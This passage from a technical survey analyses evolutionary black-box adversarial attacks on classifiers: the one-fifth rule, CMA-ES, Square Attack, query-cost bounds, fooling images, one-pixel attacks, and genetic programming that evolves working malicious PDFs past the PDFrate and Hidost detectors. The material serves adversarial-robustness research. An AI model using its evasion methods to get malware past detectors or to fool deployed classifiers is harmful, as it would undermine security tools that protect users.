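Starting from a step size of 1, one success gives 2, and four failures then give 1.68, 1.41, 1.19 and 1. One success and four failures cancel exactly. More generally, if a share $p$ of the children succeed, the average change in $\log_2 \sigma$ per query is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}$$

which is zero when $p = 1/5$. This is the one-fifth rule. If more than one child in five succeeds, the steps grow, and if fewer do, they shrink.

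The rule works as a feedback loop because success depends on the step size. On a smooth loss, a very small random step is an improvement about half the time, since a random direction is as likely to lead up as down. The rule therefore lengthens the steps until overshooting brings the success rate down towards one in five. This explains where the step size settles but doesn't establish that one in five is the best rate for any particular model.

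The printed rule also counts a tie as a success, so the step size doubles when the model returns the same score for parent and child. A run of ties therefore makes the search take increasingly large steps, which may move it off a plateau or away from a good position.

Meunier and colleagues wrote the change to each tile as $\epsilon \tanh(z)$ and searched over $z$. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no candidate can exceed the perturbation bound $\epsilon$. But adversarial changes tend to lie at the bound itself, where $z$ is infinite, so the search works best when its steps can grow quickly. The step size doubles after each success, so ten successes in a row multiply it by 1,024.

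For the same reason, they preferred Cauchy random numbers, which take extreme values far more often than Gaussian ones. With a step size of 1 and a start at $z = 0$, about 30% of Cauchy draws put a tile beyond 96% of the bound, compared with about 5% of Gaussian draws.

### CMA-ES

The (1+1)-ES uses the same step size in every direction. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also adapts the shape of its distribution. Each generation draws $\lambda$ candidates:

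$$x_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C), \qquad k = 1, \dots, \lambda$$

The covariance matrix $C$ is a square table with one row and one column for each value in the search. Its diagonal entries set how widely each value varies, and the other entries set which values tend to change together. The cloud of candidates is round if $C$ is the identity matrix, and otherwise it is stretched, possibly at a slant.

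After the queries, the attacker updates the centre, the step size and the matrix. The new centre is a weighted average of the best $\mu$ candidates:

$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_{i:\lambda}$$

where $x_{i:\lambda}$ is the $i$-th best. The weights depend only on rank. Hansen suggests keeping about half the candidates and letting the weights fall in equal steps, which for the four pixel candidates above means weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The centre then moves from the original image to (+2.33, −0.67, +1.67, −0.33), and the log odds there rise from −3 to −1.53. That is slightly worse than A itself. CMA-ES gives up A anyway, because an average over several good candidates tends to cancel their individual accidents, such as the opposite changes that A and B made to the second pixel.

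CMA-ES sets the step size $\sigma$ from the path of the centre over recent generations. Three steps of length 1 in the same direction cover a distance of 3, while three steps at right angles to one another, as random steps in a high-dimensional space roughly are, cover only about 1.7. If the path is longer than random steps would produce, the centre has kept moving in a similar direction, so $\sigma$ grows. If the steps cancel, the path is short and $\sigma$ shrinks. This method can adjust $\sigma$ even in a generation where the best candidate improves very little.

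The matrix update makes successful steps more likely to recur:

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_1\, p\,p^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_i\, y_i^{\mathsf T}, \qquad y_i = \frac{x_{i:\lambda} - m}{\sigma}$$

Each $y_i$ is the step from the old centre to a good candidate, and $p$ is a running record of the centre's movement. The learning rates $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ control how quickly new evidence replaces old.

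Two variables are enough to see the effect. Start with the identity matrix and suppose the one selected step is $(1, 1)$, with a learning rate of 0.2 and no path term. The result is

$$0.8\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance has grown to 1.2 along the direction $(1, 1)$ and fallen to 0.8 along $(1, -1)$, so the next candidates will tend to raise or lower both variables together. A step and its opposite give the same product, so the update is the same whether the step raised both variables or lowered them. The formula therefore includes the path $p$, in which opposite steps cancel.

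Measuring the steps from the old centre also matters. Hansen compares this with measuring the spread of the good candidates around their own average, which is the new centre, on a linear function where the best 50 of 150 candidates survive. The distribution stretches in the direction of progress when the steps are measured from the old centre, but shrinks in that direction when they are measured from the new one, and the search can then stall before it gets near an optimum.

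### What the full matrix costs

If a photograph is tiled in blocks of 13 by 13 pixels, there are 1,587 values to search, and the covariance matrix has about 1.26 million different entries. One problem with a matrix this large is computing time. CMA-ES needs a square root of the matrix to draw its candidates, which Meunier and colleagues call "catastrophically slow" in high dimension.

The other cost is in queries. According to Hansen, the matrix update needs roughly $n^2/\mu_{\mathrm{eff}}$ generations to replace most of its old content, where $n$ is the number of values and $\mu_{\mathrm{eff}}$ measures how many candidates effectively contribute to the average. He gives a quarter of $\lambda$ as a typical setting for $\mu_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Since a generation costs $\lambda$ queries, the population size cancels out:

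$$\frac{n^2}{\lambda/4} \times \lambda = 4n^2 \text{ queries}$$

For 1,587 values, the rule gives about 10 million queries. A budget of 10,000 queries covers only about 50 values. Hansen considers the rule conservative for large $n$, but even at the fastest rate he discusses, 1,587 values would take about 250,000 queries. He places that rate slightly beyond the limit of stability.

Meunier and colleagues expected the full covariance matrix to be the best choice for precise attacks when queries are limited but computing time is not. Hansen's rule makes this doubtful for image attacks of this size, because the matrix can capture only a little of the loss function's shape within the usual query budget. If CMA-ES does well on these attacks, the main reasons are probably its weighted average and step-size control.

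Ros and Hansen proposed diagonal CMA-ES in 2008. It approximates the matrix by keeping only its diagonal, so it stores 1,587 spreads instead of 1.26 million entries, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of values. However, it doesn't record which values should change together. In the two-variable example, deleting the off-diagonal entries leaves the identity matrix, so the successful step $(1, 1)$ has no effect on the matrix.

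A diagonal covariance matrix can't represent the similarity between neighbouring pixels. How much this limits the search depends on the encoding. Tiling, for example, already builds in part of that similarity.

### Square Attack

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, keeps one candidate and no distribution that it has to learn. Under an L-infinity bound, it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide and moving each stripe up or down by the full $\epsilon$ in each colour. After that, one round goes as follows:

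1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, choose $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random and give the whole square that change from the original image.
3. Query the model on the result.
4. Keep the new square only if the loss falls, and otherwise go back.

Nearly every value stays at the edge of the allowed range throughout the attack, so the search is only over signs. The squares shrink during the attack on a schedule fixed before the first query. A square covering 5% of a 299-by-299 photograph is 67 pixels wide, and one with a sixteenth of that area is about 17 pixels wide.

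Square blocks of altered pixels suit attacks on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters. A filter responds most strongly to a block of change when the block fills its whole window. Sixteen altered pixels in a 4-by-4 square completely fill four positions of a 3-by-3 filter, while the same number in a 2-by-8 strip cannot fill any.

Researchers disagree about whether Square Attack is an evolutionary method. Its loop is that of a (1+1)-ES with an unusual mutation. But an evolution strategy normally adapts its spread according to whether its mutations succeed, while Square Attack shrinks its squares at fixed points in the query budget, regardless of progress. Andriushchenko and colleagues call it random search, a tradition that dates back to Rastrigin in 1963, and mention evolution strategies as a related family. The survey by Dong and colleagues omits it from its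 table of representative evolutionary attacks.

The term "random search" adds to the confusion because Meunier and colleagues use it for sampling around a centre that never moves. Square Attack isn't random search in that sense, since every accepted square moves the centre. With a few lines of code, an attacker could replace its fixed schedule for square size with a one-fifth rule, and the result would be an evolution strategy by almost any definition. Because the two categories are so close, results for Square Attack are better evidence about square-shaped changes and simple acceptance than about random search or evolution strategies as a whole.

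### Ranks or values, one candidate or many

| Algorithm | What it carries forward | What it uses from the scores | What sets the size of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | Several candidates | Values | Fixed settings, or decay when progress stops |
| Differential evolution | Several candidates | A comparison with one rival | Distances between candidates |
| (1+1)-ES | One candidate and a step size | A comparison with the parent | Recent successes and failures |
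| CMA-ES | A centre, a step size and a full matrix | Ranks | The path of the centre and the matrix |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | A centre, a step size and one spread per value | Ranks | The path of the centre and the spreads |
| Square Attack | One candidate | A comparison with the parent | A fixed schedule |

Of the algorithms in the table, only GenAttack uses the size of the scores, so it depends on their scale. In the four-pixel example, log odds gave A a 45% chance in each draw and D a 4% chance. With plain probabilities as the fitness and the same temperature, A would get 27% and D 23%, so selection would barely favour the better candidates. The other algorithms would behave identically with either fitness, because taking log odds doesn't change which candidate is better. They don't need the logarithms that ZOO relies on, provided the model returns enough decimal places to tell two candidates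 apart.

An attacker who keeps a single candidate can update it after each query. With a population or a distribution, the attacker has to wait for the results of a whole generation, but can send those queries together, which may save time even if it doesn't reduce the number of queries.

The two designs also respond differently to a model whose answers vary at random. In the (1+1)-ES and Square Attack, a candidate that scores well by luck keeps that score, and every later child has to beat it. Differential evolution can get stuck on a lucky candidate in the same way. GenAttack queries its elite repeatedly, which wastes queries on a deterministic model but here gives the elite a new score each time. CMA-ES discards all its candidates after each generation, so a lucky score directly distorts only one update, though some of the effect remains in the distribution.

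## What the mathematics says about query cost

Some evolution strategies and some gradient estimators perform the same calculation on the same answers from the model, so choosing between them can't affect the number of queries. Any difference between the two families has to come from what the other evolutionary methods do differently, and for simple losses its possible size can be worked out in a few lines of algebra.

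### When an evolution strategy is a gradient estimator

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, start from the evolutionary side. They describe the candidates by a probability distribution $\pi(z \mid \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable settings, such as its centre. The search tries to raise the average loss of the candidates:

$$J(\theta) = \int L(z)\,\pi(z \mid \theta)\,dz$$

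Only $\pi$ depends on $\theta$, so the attacker can differentiate this without knowing the model. Writing $\nabla\pi$ as $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the result back into an average over candidates:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid \theta)\big]$$

Now take a round Gaussian with centre $m$ and a fixed width $\sigma$. Its log density is $-\|z-m\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and the gradient of that with respect to $m$ is $(z-m)/\sigma^2$. Since every candidate is $z = m + \sigma u$, this equals $u/\sigma$, and

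$$\nabla_m J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(m+\sigma u)\,u\big]$$

This is the smoothed-gradient formula used in the NES attack, with the centre of the distribution in place of the image. Moving the centre towards good candidates therefore involves the same arithmetic as estimating a gradient.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this update to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They note that other fields call it simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation or zero-order gradient estimation. They also describe an extreme version in which each candidate changes a single value, which is pure finite differences, the method ZOO uses. In other versions, the evolution-strategies gradient differs from the finite-difference gradient, but *Evolution Strategies Converges to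 Finite Differences* (2020) gives a short proof that the two converge as the number of values being optimized grows.

### Where the two families differ

The equivalence holds while the width stays fixed and the raw scores set the weights. Most evolution strategies change at least one of these.

Wierstra and colleagues show that if the same plain gradient also adjusts $\sigma$, the search becomes unstable as it approaches an optimum. The formula divides by $\sigma$, so for the same scores, a distribution ten times narrower moves the centre ten times further. They instead use the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. For the centre of a round Gaussian, this multiplies the plain gradient by $\sigma^2$, so narrower distributions take shorter steps. With this correction, the search can adapt its spread and covariance. If the width is fixed, the natural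 gradient changes only the length of the step, which the NES attack discards anyway because it uses only the gradient's signs.

A second difference is the purpose of the width. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) stresses that evolution strategies look for a region where candidates do well on average, rather than the gradient at any single point, and don't rely on tiny perturbations. Meunier and colleagues add that the (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES optimize a quantile, a score that a fixed share of the candidates beats, rather than the average.

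The quantile comes from using ranks. Suppose four candidates have losses of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Wierstra and colleagues' rank formula gives them weights of 0.48, 0.02, −0.25 and −0.25, and these would stay the same if the best candidate's loss were 5 instead of 0.4. If the attacker instead weighted each candidate by its loss minus the average loss, the same change would raise the best candidate's weight from 0.15 to 3.6 and lower the second best's from 0.05 to −1.1, so the centre would now move away from a good candidate.

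Using ranks also makes the search invariant to any increasing transformation of the loss, such as taking its logarithm. A gradient estimator that takes steps of fixed length is almost invariant too, provided its sampling distribution is narrow and the scores have enough decimal places. By the chain rule, the gradient of an increasing function $\phi(L)$ is $\phi'(L)\,\nabla L$, which has the same direction as $\nabla L$. The advantage of ranks grows as the distribution widens, because a wider distribution is more likely to include extreme scores.

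Salimans and colleagues ranked their scores but kept $\sigma$ fixed because they saw no benefit from adapting it. Their method falls between evolutionary search and gradient estimation.

### How accurate an estimate is

Suppose the loss is linear around the image, with a gradient $g$ of length 1, and the attacker searches $d$ values with $n$ mirrored pairs. Each pair measures the slope $w_i = g \cdot u_i$ exactly, and this slope is a standard normal random number. The estimate is

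$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i u_i$$

Its component along the true gradient is the average of the $w_i^2$, which has mean 1. Its squared length is a double sum with two kinds of terms:

- A direction paired with itself contributes $\mathbb{E}[w^2\|u\|^2] = d + 2$. The component of $u$ along $g$ is $w$ itself and gives $\mathbb{E}[w^4] = 3$, while each of the other $d-1$ components gives 1.
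- Two different directions contribute 1, through the component along $g$ that both contain.

There are $n$ terms of the first kind and $n(n-1)$ of the second, and the sum carries a factor of $1/n^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{n(d+2) + n(n-1)}{n^2} = \frac{n+d+1}{n}$$

Dividing the component along $g$ by the length gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient:

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}$$

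| Values searched | 50 pairs | 5,000 pairs (the usual 10,000 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| 268,203 (full photograph) | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| 7,500 (50-by-50 grid, three colours) | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 1,587 (23-by-23 grid, three colours) | 0.17 | 0.87 |

With 50 pairs on a full photograph, the estimate moves about 73 units sideways for every unit in the right direction, which gives it a cosine of 0.014 with the true gradient. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, 50.4% of the estimate's signs are correct. On the 7,500-value grid, 52.6% are correct. Ilyas and colleagues fooled the classifier on most photographs in one step with about 60% of the signs right. To reach 60% with a single estimate, an attacker would need about 28,000 pairs on the full photograph and about 800 on the grid. The real requirement is somewhat lower, because an estimate gets the signs of steep slopes right more often than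 those of shallow ones. Because each estimate is so inaccurate, the NES attack has to accumulate hundreds of small steps.

The grid's advantage is slightly smaller than it looks in the table, because the grid's cosine is between the estimate and the best blocky change, which doesn't align perfectly with the full gradient.

If an attacker knows only which half of each pair scored higher, it has only the sign of each $w_i$. On a linear loss, the estimate's component along $g$ then falls to the average of $|w_i|$, about 0.8, while the perpendicular component stays the same size. The cosine drops by 20%, and the attacker needs $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ times as many queries to restore it.

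*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) analyses an evolution strategy that fine-tunes language models. The strategy draws $N$ single candidates and weights each by how far its score lies from the average. On a linear loss, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is $\sqrt{N/d}$. For small populations, this matches the formula for mirrored pairs, but uses one query per direction instead of two. The second query of a mirrored pair adds no information on a linear loss, because the first already determines its result.

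Curvature in the loss cancels within a mirrored pair, but among single candidates it adds scatter unrelated to the slope. Dailey and colleagues' variance formula implies that pairs are the better use of queries once curvature causes more than half of the variance in the scores, if the scores are otherwise exact.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the correlation between the gradients estimated by the evolution strategy and those used in stochastic gradient descent, for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They used this correlation to build a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent that accurately predicted how evolution strategies with different population sizes would perform.

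### Progress per query

A better estimate is useful only if it gives more progress per query. Suppose a (1+1)-ES and an attacker who uses one mirrored pair per step both take steps of the same short length $s$ on a linear loss whose gradient has length $\|g\|$. A random step of length $s$ changes the loss by $s\|g\|w/\sqrt d$, where $w$ is again a standard normal random variable.

The (1+1)-ES spends one query and keeps the child only if $w$ is positive. The average of $w$, counting rejected children as zero, is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. The attacker with a pair spends two queries to learn which way is up and then always moves up. The average of $|w|$ is about 0.8, and dividing it by two queries gives 0.4 again:

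$$\text{gain per query} \approx 0.4\,\frac{s\|g\|}{\sqrt d}$$

Neither method has an advantage. On this loss, the (1+1)-ES can be modified to do better than both by having the attacker try the opposite step whenever the child fails, since that step must then succeed. This gains 0.8 for an average of 1.5 queries, or 0.53 per query.

Averaging looks inefficient here because, with $n$ pairs, the gain per step grows with $\sqrt n$ but the number of queries grows with $n$. An attacker who averages 50 pairs gains about 0.07 per query in the same units, less than a fifth of the gain per query from a single pair.

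This conclusion depends on keeping $s$ fixed, because a more accurate direction allows a longer step. Let the loss bend downwards with the same curvature $\lambda$ in every direction, like an upturned bowl. A step of length $s$ at a cosine $c$ to the gradient then gains

$$s\|g\|c - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$$

The best step length is $\|g\|c/\lambda$, and it gains $\|g\|^2c^2/2\lambda$. Since $c^2$ is about $n/d$, the gain grows in proportion to $n$, as does the number of queries. Four times as many pairs double the cosine and the best step length, so the gain is four times as large. At the best step length, averaging more pairs therefore doesn't reduce the gain per query until $n$ becomes comparable to $d$.

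| Method | Short fixed step, gain per query in units of $s\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt d$ | Best step on the bowl, gain per query in units of $\lVert g\rVert^2/(\lambda d)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| One mirrored pair, same step length every time | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 50 mirrored pairs, weighted by slope | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 50 single candidates, weighted by distance from the average score | 0.14 | 0.49 |

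The right-hand column assumes that scores are exact, that there are far fewer candidates than values, that the gradient estimates use narrow probes, and that the attacker knows the best step length. The (1+1)-ES can find its step length without extra queries. On this bowl it progresses fastest when 27% of its children succeed, and the one-fifth rule, which holds that rate at 20%, slows it by only about 7%. A gradient estimator usually relies on a step length that the attacker tuned beforehand, so it may not keep its lead in the table when the model is unfamiliar.

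*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) proves convergence for an evolution strategy with a finite population, provided that the step size $\eta$ satisfies

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{\Lambda\,(1 + C^2/N)}$$

where $\Lambda$ limits how quickly the gradient changes and $C^2$ measures the sampling noise. For mirrored pairs on a linear loss, the corresponding noise constant is $d+1$. While $N$ is much smaller than $C^2$, the permitted step grows almost in proportion to $N$, which agrees with the calculation for the bowl. Once $N$ is larger than $C^2$, further candidates barely lengthen the step.

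### Noisy scores

The comparison changes when repeated or nearby queries return scores with some random scatter. A wider distribution produces larger differences between candidates, which stand out better from the noise, but it also makes curvature more important. Dailey and colleagues derive the best compromise for single candidates:

$$\sigma_* = \left(\frac{2\,\sigma_\xi^2}{\mathrm{tr}[Q^2]}\right)^{1/4}$$

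Here $\sigma_\xi$ is the size of the noise and $\mathrm{tr}[Q^2]$ is the sum of the squared curvatures over all directions. Quadrupling the noise only doubles the width needed.

At this width, nearly every candidate can be worse than the centre it came from. Dailey and colleagues saw this when fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter language model on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 candidates per step. For most of the run, every candidate scored below the current model, yet the model kept improving. In a space with so many dimensions, all candidates lie at almost the same distance from the centre, so curvature lowers their scores by similar amounts. The remaining differences still indicate which directions are better.

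A (1+1)-ES with the same width would reject nearly all of its children. It would have to shrink its steps to find improvements, and the noise would then hide them. When Dailey and colleagues tried narrower distributions, some candidates were better than the centre, but the model learned more slowly. Moving towards only the best of the 30 candidates, with the step shortened to normal size, also worked less well than averaging. These tests concern training a model whose score jumps irregularly under tiny parameter changes. An attacker who faces deliberately noisy scores has a similar trade-off, but the noise may differ from what Dailey and colleagues measured.

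### How wide the distribution may be

A candidate drawn with width $\sigma$ lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the centre, so a width that is tiny for each value can mean a large change to the whole image. The NES attack's width of 0.001 corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.52 on a full photograph.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove how the average update behaves as $d$ grows. They assume that the loss is smooth near the centre and grows no faster than a polynomial further away, and that the length of its gradient stays bounded. If $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt d$, the average update approaches the true gradient. If $\sigma$ shrinks exactly as $1/\sqrt d$, an error from third derivatives can remain. If it shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit on some smooth losses.

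The following loss shows how the error arises:

$$L(x) = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1\,(x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2)$$

At the origin, the true slope with respect to the first value is 1. The smoothed slope is $1 + \sigma^2(d-1)/2$, because the noise in the other values makes the sum of squares positive. For a full photograph, the smoothed slope is 1.13 when $\sigma = 0.001$, which is a tolerable error, but about 14.4 when $\sigma = 0.01$. More samples wouldn't reduce this error, because the formula gives the exact average.

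Liu and Chen give a bound that separates the two sources of error when the directions have length 1. With $q$ random directions, the squared sampling error is at most

$$2\left(1+\frac{d}{q}\right)\|\nabla L\|^2 + \left(1+\frac{1}{q}\right)\frac{\mu^2\Lambda^2d^2}{2}$$

where $\mu$ is the smoothing width. The first term falls as the attacker adds directions. The second barely falls, and it grows with the square of $d$, so only a smaller width can control it.

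The (1+1)-ES has some protection against this problem because it queries the point it intends to move to. If its steps are too long, its children fail to improve on their parents and the one-fifth rule shortens the steps. A gradient estimator measures the slope using nearby points and then moves to a point it may not have queried.

### Bounds on the number of queries

The general theory gives the same dependence on $d$ as the linear loss and the bowl. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2017), Nesterov and Spokoiny proved that estimators using random Gaussian directions need at most about $d$ times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent on convex losses, which have a single basin. For smooth losses that need not be convex, Liu and Chen's survey gives the squared length of the gradient after $T$ steps as proportional to $d/T$. Reaching the same accuracy on a full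 photograph as on the 7,500-value grid would then take about 36 times as many steps.

In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015) studied convex losses observed through random samples, with two function values per sample. The remaining error falls as $\sqrt{d/T}$, so the number of queries needed for a given accuracy is again proportional to $d$. They also proved that no method can improve on this by more than constant or logarithmic factors under the same assumptions, so an attacker can avoid the factor of $d$ only if the loss has more structure.

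Evolutionary methods that use only comparisons need at least $d$ comparisons to halve the uncertainty about the position of an optimum in every one of $d$ directions. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so $T$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^T$ cases, and halving the uncertainty in every direction requires distinguishing $2^d$ cases.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query complexity of derivative-free optimization*, showed that comparisons can be nearly as good as function values when the values are noisy and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some bowl. They proved lower bounds for any method that sees the noisy values, and gave an algorithm that comes close to those bounds using only comparisons. Being limited to comparisons is a greater handicap when the values are exact. For example, $d+1$ values of a noiseless linear loss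 reveal its whole gradient, which comparisons can never give exactly.

Proofs also exist for the (1+1)-ES. *Convergence Analysis of Evolution Strategies for Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) cites a series of them from 2019 to 2024, beginning with Morinaga and Akimoto's proof of linear convergence on strongly convex functions whose gradients change at a limited rate. Linear convergence means that the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor over a fixed number of queries, but that number can be large. Based on the gain of 0.20 on the bowl, halving the gap between the current loss and the optimal loss takes about $1.7d$ queries, which is about 13,000 for the 7,500-value grid and 460,000 for the full photograph.

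### Effective dimension

The number of values in an image can greatly exceed the number of directions that matter to the loss. Salimans and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which they duplicate every input feature, which doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. An evolution strategy behaves exactly as before if its noise and learning rate are scaled to match, because half of the directions in the larger parameter space have no effect on the output.

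Golovin and colleagues (2020), in *Gradientless Descent*, proved how much a search can gain from such structure. Their method samples points at several distances from the current one and moves to the best, so it resembles an evolution strategy that tries many step sizes. They assume a smooth, strongly convex loss, or any increasing function of one, that depends on only $k$ directions out of $d$. The number of queries then grows as

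$$k\,\kappa\,\log d\,\log(R/\varepsilon)$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the smallest, $R$ is the size of the search region and $\varepsilon$ here is the accuracy. Going from 7,500 values to 268,203 multiplies $\log d$ by only 1.4.

Low effective dimension helps gradient estimation as well as evolutionary search. If only $k$ directions affect the loss, the part of an estimate perpendicular to the true gradient falls mostly in directions that don't affect the loss. Within those $k$ directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+k+1)}$, however large $d$ is. Golovin and colleagues' method also works without a known step length or a particular scale for the scores.

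The perturbation bound limits how much of this an attack can use. Under an L2 bound, movement in useless directions still uses up the allowed distance, so an attacker has to find out which directions matter or use tiling to discard most directions. Under an L-infinity bound, each value has its own allowance, so changing a pixel that doesn't affect the model's output doesn't reduce how far the others can change.

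### Crossing a boundary instead of reaching an optimum

All of these bounds describe convergence to an optimum or to a point where the gradient is zero. An attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes, which can happen far from any optimum.

A linear loss shows how much this can save. Let $\epsilon$ be the L2 bound and let $\epsilon_{\min}$ be the shortest distance at which a change along the true gradient would fool the model. A change of length $\epsilon$ in another direction succeeds if its cosine with the gradient is at least $\epsilon_{\min}/\epsilon$. Writing $r = \epsilon/\epsilon_{\min}$ and using the cosine formula, the attacker needs about

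$$\frac{2(d+1)}{r^2-1}\ \text{queries}$$

with mirrored pairs. It makes no difference whether the attacker takes one step at the end or accumulates many small ones, as long as the gradient stays the same.

| Bound relative to the shortest successful change ($r$) | 268,203 values | 7,500 values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
| 3 | 67,000 queries | 1,900 queries |
| 10 | 5,400 queries | 150 queries |

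A (1+1)-ES needs about 57% more queries than these figures, since it also ignores how large each improvement is. Weighting single candidates by score takes about half as many queries as these figures, so the methods differ by no more than a factor of about three. Tiling can reduce the number of queries by a factor of up to 36, and raising $r$ from 3 to 10 reduces it by a factor of 12. However, the shortest successful blocky change is longer than the shortest unrestricted one. If it is twice as long, $r$ falls from 10 to 5 and the number of queries on the grid rises from 150 to about 630, still far below 5,400.

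The strong dependence on $r$ may also explain why an attack's mean query count is often far above its median. On the same grid, the same method can take 150 queries for an image near the boundary and 5,000 for another. Some images need no search at all. Meunier and colleagues found that a single draw of random tiled noise can fool convolutional networks, and in such cases a proof about the speed of convergence is irrelevant to the query count.

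## The first demonstrations, 2014 to 2018

From 2014 to 2018, researchers mostly wanted to know whether evolutionary search could fool a model at all. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues reported that, on small images, their genetic algorithm needed less than a two-thousandth of the queries used by ZOO, a gradient-estimation attack. Calculations for simple losses give a difference of only about threefold between evolutionary search and gradient estimation.

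### Evolved images that people can't recognize

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved whole pictures instead of small changes to existing ones. Their classifiers were LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a larger one trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. A picture's fitness was the network's confidence that the picture belonged to a given category. The researchers had hoped to produce recognizable objects but mostly got static and abstract patterns, which the networks often classified with near certainty.

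Their algorithm keeps the best picture found so far for every category. In each round, it mutates one of these pictures, chosen at random, and the result replaces the current best in any category where it scores higher. A single query can improve the best picture in many categories, because the model returns scores for all of them.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tried two ways of representing a picture. The direct encoding lists every pixel value, and each value mutates independently. The indirect encoding uses a small evolved network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, so one mutation can change the entire picture in a regular way, for example by making it symmetrical.

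On the digits, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations under both encodings. On ImageNet, the encoding made a large difference:

| Encoding | Generations | Median confidence over the 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The network and fitness function were the same in both rows, so the gap comes from how the search represented and varied its images. Later attacks gain a similar advantage from tiling.

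Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with an extra category for the fooling images. On ImageNet, the networks' median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but 15 rounds of retraining didn't help on the digits.

These results do not show that evolutionary search was necessary, because Nguyen and colleagues also got mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence by following the true gradient. They counted generations rather than queries, and each ImageNet candidate took ten runs of the network because they averaged its score over ten crops. The task also differed from finding an adversarial example, since the search could range over all possible images instead of staying close to an original picture.

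### Malicious PDF files

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, applied evolutionary search to PDF files. They targeted two programs that use a file's structure to classify it as malicious or benign. PDFrate takes a vote among 1,000 decision trees. Hidost is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes and outputs a file's distance from it.

Each candidate was a complete file, stored as a tree of objects, and mutation deleted, inserted or replaced objects. This is genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search that developed as a way to write computer programs automatically. A variant was useful only if it still behaved maliciously, so Xu and colleagues ran the variants in an isolated virtual machine and gave the lowest possible fitness to any that had stopped working. For a working file $x$, the fitness against PDFrate was

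$$F(x) = 0.5 - \text{score}(x)$$

which is positive once PDFrate accepts the file as harmless.

The search found working variants that evaded PDFrate for all 500 malicious files, and did the same against Hidost. It used a population of 48 for at most 20 generations, or up to about 960 variants per run, with no crossover and almost no tuning. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) reports running times of about a week for PDFrate and two days for Hidost. The virtual machine required a lot of computation, which a query count doesn't include.

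An estimated gradient would be of little use against PDFrate, which is a random forest. A tiny change to one feature usually doesn't change any tree's vote, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Even when a classifier has a useful gradient, following it may not produce a PDF. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) points out that gradient attacks with full access to a PDF classifier find a list of feature values, but the attacker still has no PDF with those values. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by mutating real files.

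The study's perfect success rate doesn't show how much selection contributed, because so many cases were easy. Before any attack, Hidost recognized only 502 of the 1,384 malicious files that survived repacking, so it was already a weak detector for this collection. A single mutation got 162 of the 500 test files past PDFrate. The search also reused successful mutations on later files.

*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) later attacked the same two classifiers with the same 500 files, but used only the classifiers' decisions, not their scores. It also reached 100% evasion and reports outperforming the known methods that relied on scores.

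### One pixel

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) attacked image classifiers by changing only one pixel, by any amount. They used differential evolution with a population of 400 candidates, each a pixel position and a colour, for up to 100 generations. On CIFAR-10, a candidate's fitness was the probability the classifier gave to a target class, while on ImageNet the search minimised the probability of the correct class.

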